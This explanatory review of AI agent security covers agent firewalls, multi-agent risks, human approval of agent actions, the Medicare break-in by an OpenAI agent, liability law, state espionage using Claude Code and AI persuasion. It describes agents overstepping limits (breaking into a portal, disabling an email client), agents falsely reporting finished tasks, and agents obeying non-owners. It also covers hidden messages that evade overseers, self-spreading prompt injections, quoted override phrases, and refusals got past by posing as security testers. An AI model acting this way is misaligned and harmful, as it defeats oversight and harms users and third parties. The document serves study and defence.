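Training helped all six small open models in the study. Mistral-7B's share of test messages without a leak rose from 39% to 89%, and the share that also included everything the task needed rose from 25% to 73%. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, reached only 50% on that combined measure. The test set had 73 examples, written by the same process as the training set. But Lan and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark, where training reduced leakage by up to 40%.

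### Firewalls between agents

The restaurant may also use an agent, and that agent may have instructions to sell the most expensive menu. It can adjust its approach after every reply, and its attempts at manipulation may look like ordinary salesmanship. CaMeL's method of planning before reading fits poorly here, because the assistant can't plan a negotiation without hearing the other side. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts what can pass between the two agents in each direction.

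The incoming firewall turns the other agent's message into a form with fixed fields, which for a hotel might be the room type, price per night and cancellation policy. A language model fills in the form, and ordinary software then checks each entry and deletes anything the form does not allow. Sales pressure such as "book now or lose it" is left out because the form has no field for it. Names could still carry an instruction, so the software replaces them with identifiers, and a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3". The model that fills in the form can be fooled, but only entries that pass the check reach the assistant.

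The other firewall sits between the user's data and the assistant. It makes details vaguer according to rules for the type of task, for example by turning a home address into "the Paris area" or an exact age into "adult". It never receives the other agent's messages, so they can't influence it. A language model wrote the rules for both firewalls from sample conversations.

The researchers tested this on ConVerse, a benchmark with 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. The table gives the percentage of travel attacks that succeeded. Privacy attacks were attempts to extract information, and security attacks were attempts to change what the assistant did.

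| Model | Privacy, no firewalls | Privacy, firewalls | Security, no firewalls | Security, firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5 | 7.8 | 55.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2 | 9.2 | 32.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 1.2 |

The same model played both the assistant and the attacker, so GPT-5's high figures may partly reflect a more skilful attacker. With the firewalls on, privacy attacks against Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded 16.8% of the time across all three domains. The assistants' plans mostly stayed as good or got better, but in the privacy tests Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 87% of what the user had asked for, down from 91%.

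The firewalls' ability to share details in a rough form seems to be an important reason they work. When Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted AirGapAgent to the travel attacks, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded, compared with 5.5% for the firewalls on the same users. AirGapAgent either passes a detail in full or withholds it, which works badly when the task needs only a rough version. The comparison comes from the firewalls' own designers, but their explanation is plausible, since a travel agent needs a budget range and not last month's bank statement.

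About three-quarters of the remaining security failures were cases of upselling, mainly in insurance. An unnecessary add-on is a valid entry on the form, and only the assistant can judge whether the user wants it. In most of the other failures, the assistant made the mistake by itself. For example, when asked to tell a manager that the user was unavailable, it also sent the user's holiday details.

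A dishonest agent can also put a false price or rating in a permitted field. Abdelnabi and colleagues admit that the firewall may make this worse, because it removes the pushy language that might have aroused suspicion. Vague details such as a region, a family size and a rare allergy can together identify someone. The approach suits bookings much better than open-ended work such as programming, where nobody can list the fields in advance.

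### Two safe agents, one unsafe system

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) distinguishes closed groups of agents, which work under one system of control, from open networks, where agents from different developers deal with one another. A company that runs a closed group can at least change all of its agents. In an open network, the user's assistant may have little information about the agent it is talking to.

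*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) proposes a research field for both settings. It would study threats that arise or grow when agents interact, the defences against them, and how much those defences reduce performance and cooperation. The paper's central claim is that security is "non-compositional", meaning individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

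Suppose the user has two assistants. One, which researches restaurants, can open any web page and save notes but has no access to private data. The other, which handles accounts, can read bank letters and send emails but reads nothing written by strangers. Neither has all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta, and each could pass a security test.

The user then lets the accounts assistant read the research assistant's notes, so that it can pay the deposit. A restaurant page contains a hidden request for a bank letter, and the research assistant copies the request into its notes. The accounts assistant now has untrusted content as well as private data and a way to send messages out, and may email the letter to the attacker. Neither assistant has changed, so testing each one separately again would not reveal the problem. An "untrusted" label on the notes could prevent the theft, but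 only if both assistants' software preserved and respected it, which is harder to arrange when different companies run them.

Attackers can also combine agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker divided a harmful programming task between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them. Neither model was much use alone, but the attacker succeeded far more often with both.

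### Injections that spread

An attacker can inject an instruction that tells an agent to include the same text in everything it sends, so each agent that obeys exposes others. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite demonstrations of such self-copying prompts, and a study in which one manipulated image could spread to up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, twenty steps are enough to reach a million.

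Whether an injection spreads depends on more than how well each agent resists it. In a simple model borrowed from epidemiology, each compromised agent sends the text to $n$ new agents, and each of those obeys with probability $p$. The outbreak tends to grow if

$$np > 1$$

If a malicious message compromises 3% of the agents that receive it, a compromised agent that sends it to 20 others compromises 0.6 of them on average, and the outbreak dies out. If each compromised agent sends it to 50 others, it compromises 1.5 on average, and the outbreak grows. A success rate that seems tolerable for one assistant can therefore be too high for a well-connected network. This calculation assumes that agents respond independently, but copies of one model tend to fail together, so a given message might spread almost nowhere or almost everywhere.

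Making agents warier slows the spread of infection between them, but it also makes them cooperate less effectively. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a simulated chemistry laboratory in which instructions and "vaccines" had both effects.

### Messages hidden in ordinary text

In secret collusion, agents coordinate in a way that their overseer can't see. For example, two restaurants' booking agents could agree that "See you Friday" means "raise the price" and "See you on Friday" means "hold the price", while their overseer sees only polite confirmations. Each choice between two natural phrasings carries one bit, so ten choices can distinguish 1,024 messages.

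Motwani and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could exchange hidden messages while an equally capable overseer monitored them, without being trained to do so. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that larger models did better, as did pairs that shared background knowledge the overseer lacked. In theory, agents that share a secret key can make their messages statistically indistinguishable from innocent ones. This shows that collusion may be undetectable, but not that deployed agents collude. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a message board that investigators could later examine.

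Rewording every message before it arrives is an obvious defence against hidden channels, but it can damage the agents' work. In a test where groups of agents wrote simple computer games, 15 of 50 attempts succeeded without rewording. Four succeeded with one kind of rewording and three with another, and some hidden channels survived. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that monitoring is not enough and that permissions should limit the damage from undetected collusion. For the booking agents, this might mean a price ceiling that neither can change.

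Defences can also undermine each other. Giving every agent a cryptographic identity would help investigators trace an action to the agent that took it, but it would also let colluding agents confirm that a hidden message came from a partner.

### Cascades and incomplete logs

An error can spread through a network of agents without an attack. The dinner assistant might tell a guest's assistant that the meal is at eight, and that assistant might move a train booking, leading a third assistant to cancel a babysitter. If the time was wrong, correcting the first message does not undo the booking change or the cancellation.

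Information also degrades as agents pass it on. In a small experiment that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles and answered factual questions from the rewrites. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The prompts asked for changes of style, such as a humorous version or one for teenagers, which probably lost more information than simply relaying messages would. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date.

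Their example of a fast cascade is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. Those programs were not AI agents, though the case shows how quickly automated systems can react to one another.

Some harms leave no suspicious entry in any one agent's log. For example, a burglar could ask a user's calendar assistant which evening is free, ask the dinner assistant which part of town suits the guests, and ask a shopping assistant when someone will be home to take a parcel. Each reply is normal for its purpose, but together they may reveal when the house will be empty. An investigator would have to compare all three logs, which may belong to three companies.

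The logs may not even identify the agent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that most deployments let agents use the credentials of a person or an existing service. If one agent passes a job to a second, which passes it to a third, the logs may contain only the user's name. One proposed remedy is a provenance graph, which links each action to the prompts, data and agents that led to it, but storing one for a large network could be very expensive.

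### Bargaining and markets

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, which Abdelnabi and four co-authors presented at NeurIPS in 2024, is an early study of negotiation between language models that play different stakeholders. As its title suggests, a party to a negotiation may be a partner, a rival or a saboteur. ConVerse puts newer models in a similar position. In one of its conversations, a property agent used urgency and talk of future profits to push a home $35,000 over the user's budget. With the firewalls on, the assistant received only the property's details, including its price, and asked for something cheaper.

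Experiments on markets and repeated games, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also review, have mostly used small programs trained for one purpose. In a 2022 study, a trading program rewarded for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled others about the state of the market. In another simulation, a program could disguise spoofing (placing deceptive orders) well enough to get past improved detectors, but the disguise made the spoofing less effective. A third program played a repeated game against an opponent that was still learning. It rewarded the opponent's cooperation at first, then exploited that cooperation once it became reliable.

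These results make it plausible that agents could learn to manipulate from a profit target alone. They are weak evidence about shopping assistants, because language models are trained very differently and real markets have laws, reputations and people who complain.

### Six agents on Discord

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran on OpenClaw, had memory and email accounts, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. They talked to people and to one another on two Discord chat servers. Twenty researchers interacted with them, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to break them.

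The resulting report describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, got stuck in loops that wasted resources, passed unsafe practices to other agents and shared libellous claims about a person within their community. In one case, an agent that was supposed to keep a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the information was gone. Several agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the machine showed they had not. Such false reports are especially troublesome in a group, where another agent may act on them.

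Some attacks failed. Agents refused to help forge an email and identified a malicious broadcast as a policy violation. Agents also coordinated with each other when someone made a suspicious request to browse their configuration files, so contact between agents can spread caution as well as bad habits.

The study shows that these failures can happen with real software, but it doesn't show how often they do. The researchers were trying to cause them, and the agents had unusually broad permissions. The agents were also less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. People started most of their actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work alone.

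### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Nearly all of these findings come from settings that researchers built. They invented the users in the privacy experiments and the companies in ConVerse. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe their approach as anticipatory because it covers threats that interaction makes possible but few people have yet observed.

The most relevant field evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shapira and colleagues put its membership at 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, though not all of them were necessarily active. According to reports that Abdelnabi and colleagues cite, some agents told others to delete their accounts, ignore their system prompts or reveal API keys. Agents also volunteered details about their owners' computer systems. Abdelnabi and colleagues give no figures for how many agents complied or what their owners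 lost.

The break-in at Hugging Face is much better documented, but the agents involved all belonged to one company and were working on the same test. That makes it poor evidence of what will happen when a user's assistant bargains with a stranger's.

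## Can people supervise an agent, and who answers when it does harm?

The usual safeguard is for an assistant to ask its user before paying a stranger or emailing a private file. Meta's Rule of Two relies on this supervision when an agent needs all three risky properties at once. Approval protects users only if they notice that something is wrong, and those who miss it may also get the blame.

### What companies use and what researchers study

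*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 59 academic papers, 21 production agents and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. It sorts the ways of keeping an agent's actions in line with its user's wishes into five categories. For the products, it relies on public documentation, engineering blogs and system cards, so it may miss internal checks.

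| Mechanism | Example for the dinner assistant | Papers | Products, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The user opens the calendar to it but not the mailbox | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | It asks before each payment | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | The user writes a rule against spending over 100 dollars | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling | The user marks saved contacts as trusted and web pages as untrusted | 8 | 0 |
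| Intent anchoring | A second model compares each action with the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that companies rely on people while researchers favour methods that nobody deploys. Their counts only partly support this. Policy specification has the most papers but is also common in products, and intent anchoring has no more papers than runtime approval. The mismatch is clearest for trust labelling. Research and products also differ within policy specification. Researchers design formal languages that most users could not write, while products mostly accept plain-English instructions, which the model might not follow.

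They also find that every mechanism either requires a lot of effort from the user or gives weak protection. Runtime approval can protect strongly, but a single programming task may trigger dozens of prompts. Scope configuration is easier, but the scope tends to grow as users click "always allow", and only two of the products had a way to shrink it. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an overly broad scope. Having a model write the formal rules saves effort, but one such system, AgentSpec, missed nearly 30% of the rules it needed. Intent anchoring requires no effort from users, but they cannot see why it blocked something. The researchers rated these burdens by their own judgement, without a user study.

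### Forty prompts a day

Suppose an assistant asks for approval 40 times on each of 250 working days, or 10,000 times a year, and 10 of those requests are harmful. Suppose also that a user catches 90% of the harmful requests when spending 15 seconds on each request, but only 15% when spending two seconds. A filter could instead approve routine requests and pass on only 1,000, including nine of the 10 harmful ones, for the user to read carefully.

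| Arrangement | Hours a year | Harmful requests that go through |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review of everything | 42 | 1 |
| Quick review of everything | 6 | 8.5 |
| Careful review of what the filter passes on | 4 | 1.9 |

The careful user spends about a working week each year to stop nine requests, and will probably start clicking faster. The filter keeps most of the protection and takes a tenth of the time. But no person sees the harmful requests it approves, so an attacker would try to make an attack look routine. RTBAS, a system of this kind that Wang and colleagues mention, stopped every targeted attack in its own tests and made the agent only 2% less useful, but none of the 21 products used it.

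Anthropic has published real approval rates for its programming agent, Claude Code. Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to a figure quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These rates are weak evidence of carelessness because most requests are safe. A perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.9%.

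In a test that Anthropic ran, the testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a website for software developers. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Unless the later commands were harder to recognise, the testers were paying less attention by then.

Wang and colleagues compare this with web browsers, where they say users click through more than 90% of security warnings. But their source for that figure is a study based on interviews with analysts in security centres about false alarms, so it is not evidence of how web users respond to warnings.

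### Should software approve instead?

Resilient Cyber argues that human approval is not a meaningful control. Anthropic seems to hold a similar view, because in August it made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier decides whether each command may run. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Hyrax reports that its performance did not decline during long sessions.

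Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It says auto mode users among its business customers submit about 25% more code changes. The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are a reason to expect worse results against attackers who study the classifier, but 89% is still far better than 13.6%.

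Auto mode also weakens one of Wang and colleagues' arguments. They treat the fact that none of the 21 products used automated judging as large-scale evidence that people are more reliable, but a few months later one of the best-known products on their list had it on by default. Companies might also have chosen approval prompts because they are easy to build and move responsibility onto the user, even if they protect poorly.

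Their other arguments hold up better. No model, however capable, can determine who counts as "the other guests" if the user never said. An injection that works on the agent may also work on a judge that reads the same text. And if a user limits an agent to one folder, ordinary software can enforce that limit without inferring anyone's intentions. On fatigue, they reply that researchers improved browser warnings with simpler language and safer defaults, and could do the same for agents.

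The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. A classifier may be better at recognising a command that sends passwords to an unknown server, but only the user knows whether they want to spend 90 dollars on a deposit. Users' behaviour fits this division, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes and 3% of individual prompts. Many of these rejections probably prevented no harm and reflected a preference for another approach, but the model lacked information about that preference. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often.

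For the dinner, the user could approve the restaurant, the guest list and the total cost once, before any payment. Ordinary software could then hold the assistant to those choices.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The operator then protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash.

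One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes. Automation had taken over the routine flying that would have kept them in practice, but they were still responsible for the emergency.

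An approval prompt can put a user in a similar position. Suppose the assistant asks to pay a deposit to a false account and the user clicks "approve". The log records the user's consent, but it may not record that this was the fifty-first prompt of the day, or that the prompt didn't show that the account number came from a stranger's web page. If people catch only about one dangerous request in twenty after that many prompts, the click is a poor reason to make the user bear the whole loss.

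Users are not always blameless, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that turns off all permission prompts and has the word "dangerously" in its name. A programmer who uses it on a computer with access to customer records has taken a foreseeable risk. Responsibility depends on whether the person had the information to recognise the problem, the time to consider it and the power to stop it.

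### Five parties and a missing deposit

Several companies may have helped to send that deposit to the wrong account, and each can point to another.

| Party | What it controls | What it might say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How well the model resists hostile text | Someone else chose the tools and the task |
| Scaffold maker | Which actions need approval and what the log records | The model produced the bad request |
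| Deploying firm | Which accounts and data the agent can reach | It had no way to inspect the model |
| User | The request, the settings and the approvals | They could not see what the assistant had read |
| Third party, such as the restaurant | Only its own systems | It agreed to none of this |

Each defence may be partly true, but if a court accepted all of them, the restaurant would bear the cost of its empty table. Contracts can divide the loss among the first four parties, but they cannot bind the restaurant, which signed nothing. The restaurant also has the least information, because the logs belong to the other parties.

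One company may play several of these roles. OpenAI was the developer, operator and user when one of its agents broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, so it could not blame anyone else in those roles.

### The Medicare portal

TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the agent had a harmless task, which was to find public figures on government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. Then it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the break-in.

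Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, an internal model without the usual public safeguards, enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
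| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |

OpenAI's email said the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or personal information. The prime minister first disclosed the incident publicly two weeks after the email, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

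OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had wanted to establish more of the facts before reporting it, but should have shared what it knew much sooner (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Services Australia therefore depended on the company responsible for the breach to learn of it.

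The government was also slow, taking nine days to pass the news from that inbox to the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. OpenAI had chosen a channel meant for the public, and a direct call to the government would probably have been faster.

By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended, and it was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day searching its records. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. His advice was sensible, since the portal had a flaw, but it would mean that organisations that never chose to deal with the agent would pay to defend against it.

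The harm seems to have been small, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article says that the agent broke no current law, but the evidence it reports does not settle whether the access was legal. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

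On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review without publishing the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, under which the government would only "consider" making reporting mandatory and time-bound. New duties were therefore not yet certain, although some headlines suggested they were. The plan to create an AI safety regulator is firmer, and the government intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

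OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting. A deadline would have to specify the event from which it is counted. A rule requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have brought the notice forward by almost four weeks, but only a duty to monitor agents could have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

### May an agent enter a shop for its user?

The Medicare agent broke in. It is harder to say whether an agent may legally use a website when its user is allowed to enter but the site's owner forbids agents.

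Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, an AI browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon called this covert access and a security risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents do not look at its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both claims could be true. A judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store in March 2026, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August.

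The case turned on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the reasoning:

1. "Whoever" means a person, and the assistant is a tool.
2. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.
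3. The user therefore accesses Amazon's computers, and Perplexity does not.

The court also worried that a broader reading could make criminals of people who simply use an AI browser.

A 2016 precedent favoured Amazon. The same court had held that Facebook could shut out a company called Power Ventures even though users had willingly shared their passwords with the company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In the Perplexity case, the judges said the earlier decision had mainly concerned authorisation and had assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook.

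The ruling is narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A court could rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts a shop directly, even if the user sees no difference between it and the product in this case.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). A judge trimmed the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed, Eslinger reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).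 The case has not yet reached a final judgment.

Website owners can still rely on their terms of service. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won an appeal under the anti-hacking law after it collected public LinkedIn profiles. But a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and LinkedIn obtained $500,000 and a permanent ban.

For a consumer's agent, the agreement may bind only the consumer. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September, it told shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that Amazon's complaints were all about Meta's conduct, such as not having its agent identify itself, yet Meta is not a party to those conditions. Under the appeals court's reasoning, too, the user is the one who accesses the site. This does not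 mean that shoppers will be sued, but the conditions and the court's reasoning both place formal responsibility on someone who cannot change how the agent works.

### Proposals for liability

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would help OpenAI little in a case like Medicare, because its agent did not reach the portal through a customer's browser. Intent would be the harder issue, because OpenAI says it did not intend the access, and an anti-hacking law that requires intent may not cover a company whose agent breaks in without being told to.

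Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence that would fill this gap. According to the Guardian, as reported in UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a developer could be guilty if its model took harmful actions that the developer had not taken reasonable measures to prevent. But nobody has settled which measures are reasonable for an agent. The threat of prosecution also discourages companies from searching their own records, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident through such a search. The plan is expected to give some protection to companies that report incidents promptly.

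Most other proposals concern compensation. Under negligence law, the injured party must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. A restaurant, for example, would struggle to prove either without the company's logs. One remedy is to require companies to hand over their logs, or to presume they were at fault if they kept none.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its agent does, however careful it was. Suppose monitoring costs a company 30,000 dollars a year and would prevent 50,000 dollars of expected losses to outsiders. If the company never pays for those losses, it saves money by not monitoring. If it pays for all of them, monitoring leaves it 20,000 dollars better off. The injured party also doesn't have to argue about what counts as reasonable care. The main objection is that a developer may have to pay for decisions it did not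 make, such as a customer's choice to give the agent an administrator's password. This is especially hard on developers who release models for anyone to modify.

Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect. The EU's revised directive of 2024 expressly treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals, so a restaurant company could not use it to claim for a table left empty. It is also unclear when an agent that sometimes obeys hostile text counts as defective, since every available model occasionally does so.

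Another approach is to treat the deploying firm like an employer, who usually pays for what staff do wrong in the course of their work. The injured party would not have to find out whether the model or the scaffold was at fault. The firm could object that it cannot inspect the model, and that a large supplier may refuse any contract that shares the cost. Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that there is money for compensation, but insurers have little claims history, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

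Making the agent legally responsible looks like the weakest option. An agent has no money, so someone would have to fund it, and a company could limit its own losses by giving the agent very little.

The employer approach seems the most practical starting point for a restaurant or government agency harmed by an agent, because it gives them one identifiable party to claim from. That party could recover its costs from whoever supplied the faulty part. For a personal assistant, that party should normally be the company that provides the service, since a user who asked for a table for six did not choose the model, write the scaffold or decide what the approval prompt would show.

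## How can agents be used against the public?

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent unintended harm, but it does less to stop operators who use agents to hurt people on purpose. A spy can use an agent to hack a ministry, a marketing firm can use one to run fake newspapers, and a police unit can use one to compile files on dissidents. These agents are following their operators' instructions, so making them harder to hijack would mainly benefit those operators.

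Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's reports on customers it has banned. The company chooses which cases to publish and says they are not typical, so the cases show what some operators have done but not how often.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code for espionage. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into "a handful". Claude is trained to refuse such work, but the group got around this by posing as security firms testing defences and splitting the work into tasks that each looked legitimate.

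Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets, approved the step from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided what data to keep. The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In one of the company's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so Claude did about 96% of the work by time. Its share would be zero if one counted only the decisions that the group reserved for people.

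Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Some suspected a marketing motive, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Critics quoted in Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, including the security expert Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical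 traces that let defenders look for an attack on their own systems. They also expected existing defences to catch the group's open-source tools.

The missing traces are a serious objection, because outsiders could not check the account without them. The point about familiar tools is weaker, because Anthropic itself had said that the group relied on standard tools, and argued that the novelty was how little human work they took to run.

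### Later cases

Criminals were using Claude before this campaign came to light. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common misuse was making offensive tools such as malware, found in 67.3% of the accounts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

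Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes indicators of compromise for several cases. It says GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

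Greater autonomy did not always mean greater harm. Anthropic says a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, and that no operation needed a technique unknown to defenders. Agents reduced the labour an attack required. One politically motivated attacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets and combined the stolen records with earlier leaks. The resulting website let visitors search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Those people could have done little to prevent this because other organisations held their data.

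### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

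| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points.

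The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. It normally replied almost at once with about 300 words and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under these limits. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

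In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

These effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

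### From changed opinions to changed elections

None of these experiments measured votes, so they do not show how a shift in opinion translates into votes. Suppose that a campaign gets 50,000 people in an electorate of a million to have such a conversation, and assume, without evidence, that 2% of them switch to its side from its rival. The campaign gains 1,000 votes and the rival loses 1,000, so the margin moves by 0.2 percentage points. That would decide only a very close election.

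Reaching those 50,000 people may be the harder part. The participants were paid, but voters can ignore a stranger's message. Rival campaigns can use the same models, which might cancel out some of the effect or give more power to the companies that decide what the models will argue for.

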